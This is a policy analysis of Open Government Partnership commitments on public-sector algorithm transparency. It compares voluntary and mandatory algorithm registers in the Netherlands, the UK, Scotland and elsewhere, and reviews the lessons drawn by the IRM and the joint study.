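The IRM rated 11 of these 12 commitments. It called New Zealand's first "noteworthy" without giving it a level on the ambition scale. None of the other ten reached the top level for ambition, and four were "unclear". Three of the 11, all from the current Dutch plan, have had only a design review. The IRM rated the other eight for completion, and found five at least substantially complete and three limited. Only five have a results rating: one "moderate", two "marginal" and two with no notable results. Scotland's "major"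 is the highest result in the table, but it comes from a different assessor and covers far more than the register.

These cases come from OGP's own lists and examples, and from other plans by some of the same countries. The table covers at most six of the 27 members that OGP's guide lists. OGP also lists 163 commitments on digital governance, but that category covers more than algorithms, so it can't be used as the total number of algorithm commitments. The table omits Uruguay, Italy and Austin because OGP's descriptions of their commitments include no ratings, though they may have been assessed elsewhere. The selection probably makes the record look better than it is, because OGP chose several of these commitments as examples for other governments to follow.

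## What weaknesses recur, and what lessons did OGP draw?

Five problems recur across countries. The IRM has documented three of them directly: civil society loses touch with the work once a plan is under way, milestones end in a study or a prototype, and commitments stall when a few people leave. The other two concern disclosure. Agencies can choose whether to disclose an algorithm, and what they disclose may be of little use. The IRM has criticised commitments that created no duty to publish, but most of the evidence about algorithm registers comes from other sources.

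### Registers that agencies can stay out of

A voluntary register contains only the algorithms that agencies are willing to disclose, and an agency that expects criticism of a system has a reason not to list it. Journalists and other readers can use the register to look into listed systems, but they can't use it to find unlisted ones or to tell whether an absent agency has any algorithms.

The IRM criticised French and Dutch commitments for creating no duty to publish, but it did not establish what share of the government's algorithms the Dutch register contained.

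That register has since grown from 109 algorithms in April 2023 to more than 1,300, covering 326 public bodies, according to a February 2026 session in the Open Government Partnership's *Open Algorithms Network Public Webinars*. Dutch agencies may have expected registration to become mandatory, so this growth may not show that voluntary registers fill up without compulsion. When Scotland launched its own register in 2023, the Scottish AI Alliance, a partnership between the Scottish Government and an innovation centre, wrote that the Dutch one would become mandatory from 2025.

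### Entries that leave out what matters

An entry that names a system and describes its purpose may still not help the people the system has affected. Someone who wants to contest a benefit decision needs to know what data the system used, how it influenced the official, how often it makes mistakes and where to appeal. The evidence that entries often lack these details comes from outside the IRM.

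The Dutch register records which impact assessments agencies have carried out for each system. By February 2026, agencies had done about 500, of which 304 concerned data protection. Unless some assessments cover several algorithms, more than 60% of the entries have no assessment. Simple systems may not need one, so the gap is only weak evidence of neglect.

*Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, describes a similar gap in other countries. Agencies mostly carried out their own impact assessments, often did not publish them, and rarely gave a substantial role to the people a system would affect.

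Officials sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. For example, a fraudster who knows what a detection system looks for can try to evade it. The study accepts some of these arguments but warns against broad claims that disclosure would create security risks. When New York's city council debated a law on disclosing police surveillance systems, experts testified that the required disclosures would inform the public without giving enough detail for anyone to game a system.

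### What happened when disclosure became mandatory

The UK and Scotland have both moved from voluntary to mandatory disclosure, so they offer a test of whether a mandate fixes either problem.

The Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* describes the two tiers of the UK's template. The first briefly describes what a tool does and why officials use it. The second covers technical specifications, data, risks and procurement. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to publish these records, according to the UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. It set out the details that December in its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). Officials have dated the mandate to both 2024 and January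 2025, perhaps because of the gap between the announcement and the detailed policy.

The mandate covers central departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies with some autonomy from ministers). English councils can choose whether to take part, which is a large gap because councils run services such as social care. The UK Government requires records only for tools in current use, though it defines a tool broadly enough to include statistical models as well as AI. Agencies may withhold information, for example if it could harm law enforcement.

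The UK had 59 records when OGP's Support Unit wrote its success story, apparently in 2025. By April 2026 it had 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The government met a target to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified as of March 2025. The target excluded the departments' associated public bodies, and meeting it shows full coverage only if departments searched thoroughly for their tools.

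Scotland's register opened in March 2023 with what the Scottish AI Alliance called a "modest number" of systems. A year later, the Scottish Government announced in *Increasing AI transparency* that registration would become mandatory, first for its own departments and then in phases across the public sector. Its *Record your AI system* goes further than the UK's rule by also requiring agencies to record systems they are considering, developing or testing, so people could object to a system before officials use it on anyone.

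Two years after the announcement, the register held "20+" use cases, according to the Scottish AI Alliance's *Trustworthy, ethical and inclusive* (2026). The Dutch register has around fifty times as many entries, for a population about three times the size of Scotland's. The comparison is rough because the Dutch register covers algorithms in general and many more public bodies have joined it. Still, 20 or so entries is very few for a duty meant to cover the whole public sector.

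The gaps matter because outsiders would struggle to learn about a system missing from the register another way. In November 2025, someone used a freedom of information request to ask the Scottish Government which AI systems it used, who supplied them and what they cost. In its reply, published in *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2026), the government pointed to the register for the systems and said it had no other central list. It declined to look for the suppliers and costs because the search would exceed the £600 limit for such requests. The reply also suggests that the register leaves out live AI tools that the government provides centrally.

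The UK's count probably rose faster because officials sought out the records. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who led the UK rollout, told the Support Unit that agreement in a meeting does not mean teams will submit records immediately. Her team approached departments first and arm's-length bodies later, and worked with chief data officers to map the tools in use. The Scottish Government's *Open Government action plan 2021 to 2025* records that Scottish officials were putting the governance policy and risk tool first.

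There is less reason to think a mandate makes entries more detailed. Australia has required government agencies to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) described a study led by University of Sydney researchers, who found that many agencies' statements were hard to find or uninformative. The news site Region (2026) reported that some statements were quite informative while others gave little detail.

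The Australian statements describe an agency's general approach to AI, so they are only indirect evidence about records of individual tools. The UK template is more specific, which should make a missing answer easier to spot. But a record can be vague even with every field filled in, and counting the records does not show how many are vague.

### The case for starting with a voluntary scheme

A voluntary period lets officials test a template before it becomes mandatory. The UK had more than two years between launching its template and announcing the mandate, and Scotland had one year. Estonia translated and piloted the UK template. A government that imposes a bad template on every department may get many useless records, and may then struggle to persuade departments to fill in a better one.

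Another reason is political. The joint study notes that legislation is slow and depends on political will, so officials who want to act may have only voluntary measures, which they hope will make it easier to pass a law later. In New Zealand, civil society has called for a law to replace the voluntary Algorithm Charter.

But a voluntary scheme can also go on indefinitely, and agencies that dislike it can wait. The need for testing doesn't fully explain the delay either, since the UK kept revising its template after the mandate. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Hess-Rheingans, Hart and colleagues) describes changes that drew on the rollout, and in 2026 the government was considering further recommendations from an international review. A short trial with a fixed start date for the duty would keep most of the benefit.

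### Civil society after the plan begins

Civil society groups usually have the most influence while a government is writing its plan. If they lose contact after that, officials can deliver a weaker version of the commitment, and outsiders may not notice until the IRM reports on it.

The IRM has found this problem in several places. In New Zealand it found limited consultation with outsiders, though it was the Council for Civil Liberties that complained about the closed working group. In its results report on the UK's 2021–2023 plan, the Open Government Partnership found that ministers changed so often in the early months that civil society groups did not always know how commitments were progressing.

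The UK had a longer interruption during its next plan. The multi-stakeholder forum did not meet for 17 months after the July 2024 election, according to a draft results report that OGP released for public comment in August 2026. Officials thought they could not restart the forum without a responsible minister, and nobody held that role.

McDevitt, writing outside the IRM, found that formal collaboration on Scotland's data commitment, which included the AI register, ended once the first milestones were drafted. But the government's data team ran regular events that were open to anyone and often drew 100 to 200 people. These events are better than New Zealand's closed group, although attending them gives people no say over what the team delivers.

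Inviting civil society more often would only partly solve this, because many groups lack the money and staff to take part. Paying them to take part might make them less willing to criticise the government. People in Scotland's process told McDevitt that smaller community organisations already depend on the government for funding and may be reluctant to challenge it.

The UK's 2021–2023 procurement commitment is an example of sustained involvement. An advisory group with outside members discussed the procurement bill while officials were drafting it, and the IRM gave the commitment its top rating for results. The government had its own reasons to replace EU procurement rules, so the group was not solely responsible for those results.

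### Studies and tools with no next step

A government can finish such work with no notable results, as the UK did with its algorithm commitment. The IRM listed that commitment among those with ambitious aims but vague milestones, and raised a similar concern about the new Dutch commitments.

Two other commitments in the UK plan set up working groups, one on diversity and inclusion and one on freedom of information. Neither group's work led to a commitment in the next plan.

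The IRM praised that next plan for its more specific milestones, and the government fully or substantially completed all four of its commitments, none of which concerned algorithms. In its review, the Open Government Partnership attributed the plan's narrow scope mainly to limited resources and too little time for outreach. A government that promises only what it is sure it can deliver may well drop newer subjects such as algorithms.

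Meanwhile, the UK announced its mandate for transparency records outside its OGP plan, in response to a consultation on AI policy. Work on algorithms continued even though the plan had no commitment on them, so the IRM had nothing to rate when the most important change took place.

Participants at an OGP webinar in October 2026 discussed the opposite problem, in which generative AI pilots quietly become permanent without going through the usual procurement and accountability processes. A milestone requiring a published decision at the end of each pilot would help with both problems.

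### Few staff, changing ministers and short budgets

A commitment that depends on a few officials can stop when they leave, as the IRM found with the first Dutch algorithm commitment. A change of government can also delay work, as the IRM found in New Zealand.

McDevitt described Scotland's open government team as small and dedicated, with limited institutional backing. Officials often see open government as an addition to their normal work, so they put it off when budgets are tight. The public sector had a hiring freeze in 2024, and in early 2026 the government confirmed plans to cut 11,000 public sector jobs.

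Governments can still deliver commitments during disruption. UK policy teams kept delivering theirs while the forum was suspended. The Open Government Partnership's *Netherlands Results Report 2020-2022* records that the Dutch government substantially or fully completed ten of 13 commitments despite internal changes and competing priorities.

The IRM's observations on the UK's 2021–2023 plan offer a possible explanation: commitments attached to existing programmes had steady funding and staff, while standalone ones often lacked support from both government and civil society. A register would probably last longer if officials had to complete an entry before buying or launching a system, because procurement staff would then be responsible for the work.

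### The IRM's recommendations and the joint study

The IRM's recommendations are the most closely tied to rated commitments. The IRM advised France, the Netherlands and New Zealand on opening algorithms, publishing assessments and setting targets. It also suggested that the UK put all the plan's materials, including information on implementation, on a single webpage. It based this advice on what individual plans lacked and did not compare results under voluntary and mandatory rules.

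The 2021 joint study is broader but doesn't use the ratings. Its researchers compiled more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments and interviewed officials and civil society members in six countries and two cities. They also drew on a workshop with OGP members with algorithm commitments in their plans. The study came out before the IRM had rated the results of most commitments in this record.

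The study's first lesson is that binding law and clear incentives within agencies make enforcement more consistent. Pressure from the media and campaigners also helps, because officials want to avoid scandal.

The study also recommends broad, shared definitions of the systems that policies cover, based on how officials use those systems. Agencies get confused when one policy refers to "algorithms" and another to "automated decision systems". It also warns against dividing systems rigidly into high and low risk, because a system that looks low-risk may operate where nobody scrutinises it, while a high-risk one may already face strong oversight.

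The other three lessons are to fit information to its audience, give affected people a formal role with enough time and money, and coordinate the agencies involved. Coordination matters most when a private vendor supplies part of a system, because that part may otherwise fall outside the disclosure rules.

The study did not try to measure which policies work, and it called the evidence on their effects limited. It relied heavily on the people implementing the policies, who know a lot about practical obstacles but may overrate the results.

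### The Open Gov Guide

In the Open Government Partnership's Open Gov Guide, the Support Unit turns ideas like these into a list of reforms. Several would address the weaknesses above:

- A register should cover more than source code, for example a system's purpose, training data, outputs and effects in the real world.
- People affected by an automated decision should receive a notice and have a way to challenge the decision or ask for exclusion from the system.
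- Independent bodies and civic groups should audit systems regularly.
- The public should be able to complain to a court, an ombudsperson or a similar body.

The Support Unit admits that governments need more research to know which approaches work best, though it says early research shows positive effects. That research includes studies in which public scrutiny helped identify bias in algorithms. These findings support openness in general, but don't show that a commitment to a register or a complaint route will succeed.

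The guide's examples also don't reliably show results, because the Support Unit chose them to illustrate what a government could promise. They include the first Dutch commitment without mentioning that the IRM rated its completion "limited".

### The Open Algorithms Network

OGP relaunched its network for officials working on algorithms in 2025. The first meeting, that March, was about telling people when an algorithm has played a part in a decision about them. OGP's *The Open Algorithms Network is Back!* contrasts this with registers and published source code, which make a system visible as a whole. A person can read a register entry without learning that officials used the system in their case.

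France presented a practical way to tell people when an agency has used an algorithm in a decision. French law requires agencies to do this and to inform people of their rights, but the full legal notice was too long and expensive to send by text message. The government's digital directorate worked with experts in behavioural science and plain language on a short message with a link to the details. Estonia showed a portal where people can see which agencies have accessed their data and why, which is useful but doesn't explain the agencies' decisions.

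Later sessions returned to some of the same weaknesses. In February 2026, Canadian officials explained that the score from their impact assessment determines how much notice, explanation, peer review and human oversight a system needs. Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law warned that agencies can word an assessment to obscure harm and make a bad system look legitimate. She wanted assessments to leave open the option of not using the system.

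A June 2026 session gave the clearest example of the public changing a project. San José, California, planned to mount AI cameras on city vehicles to detect potholes, blocked bike lanes, homeless encampments and vehicles that people were living in. Residents who had received training on AI systems objected that the cameras would criminalise homelessness without addressing its causes, and the city shifted the project's focus to road safety.

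The network's lessons come from what officials, researchers and campaigners say about their own work, most of which the IRM has not rated. For instance, OGP describes the French text messages but does not report how many recipients followed the link or contested a decision.
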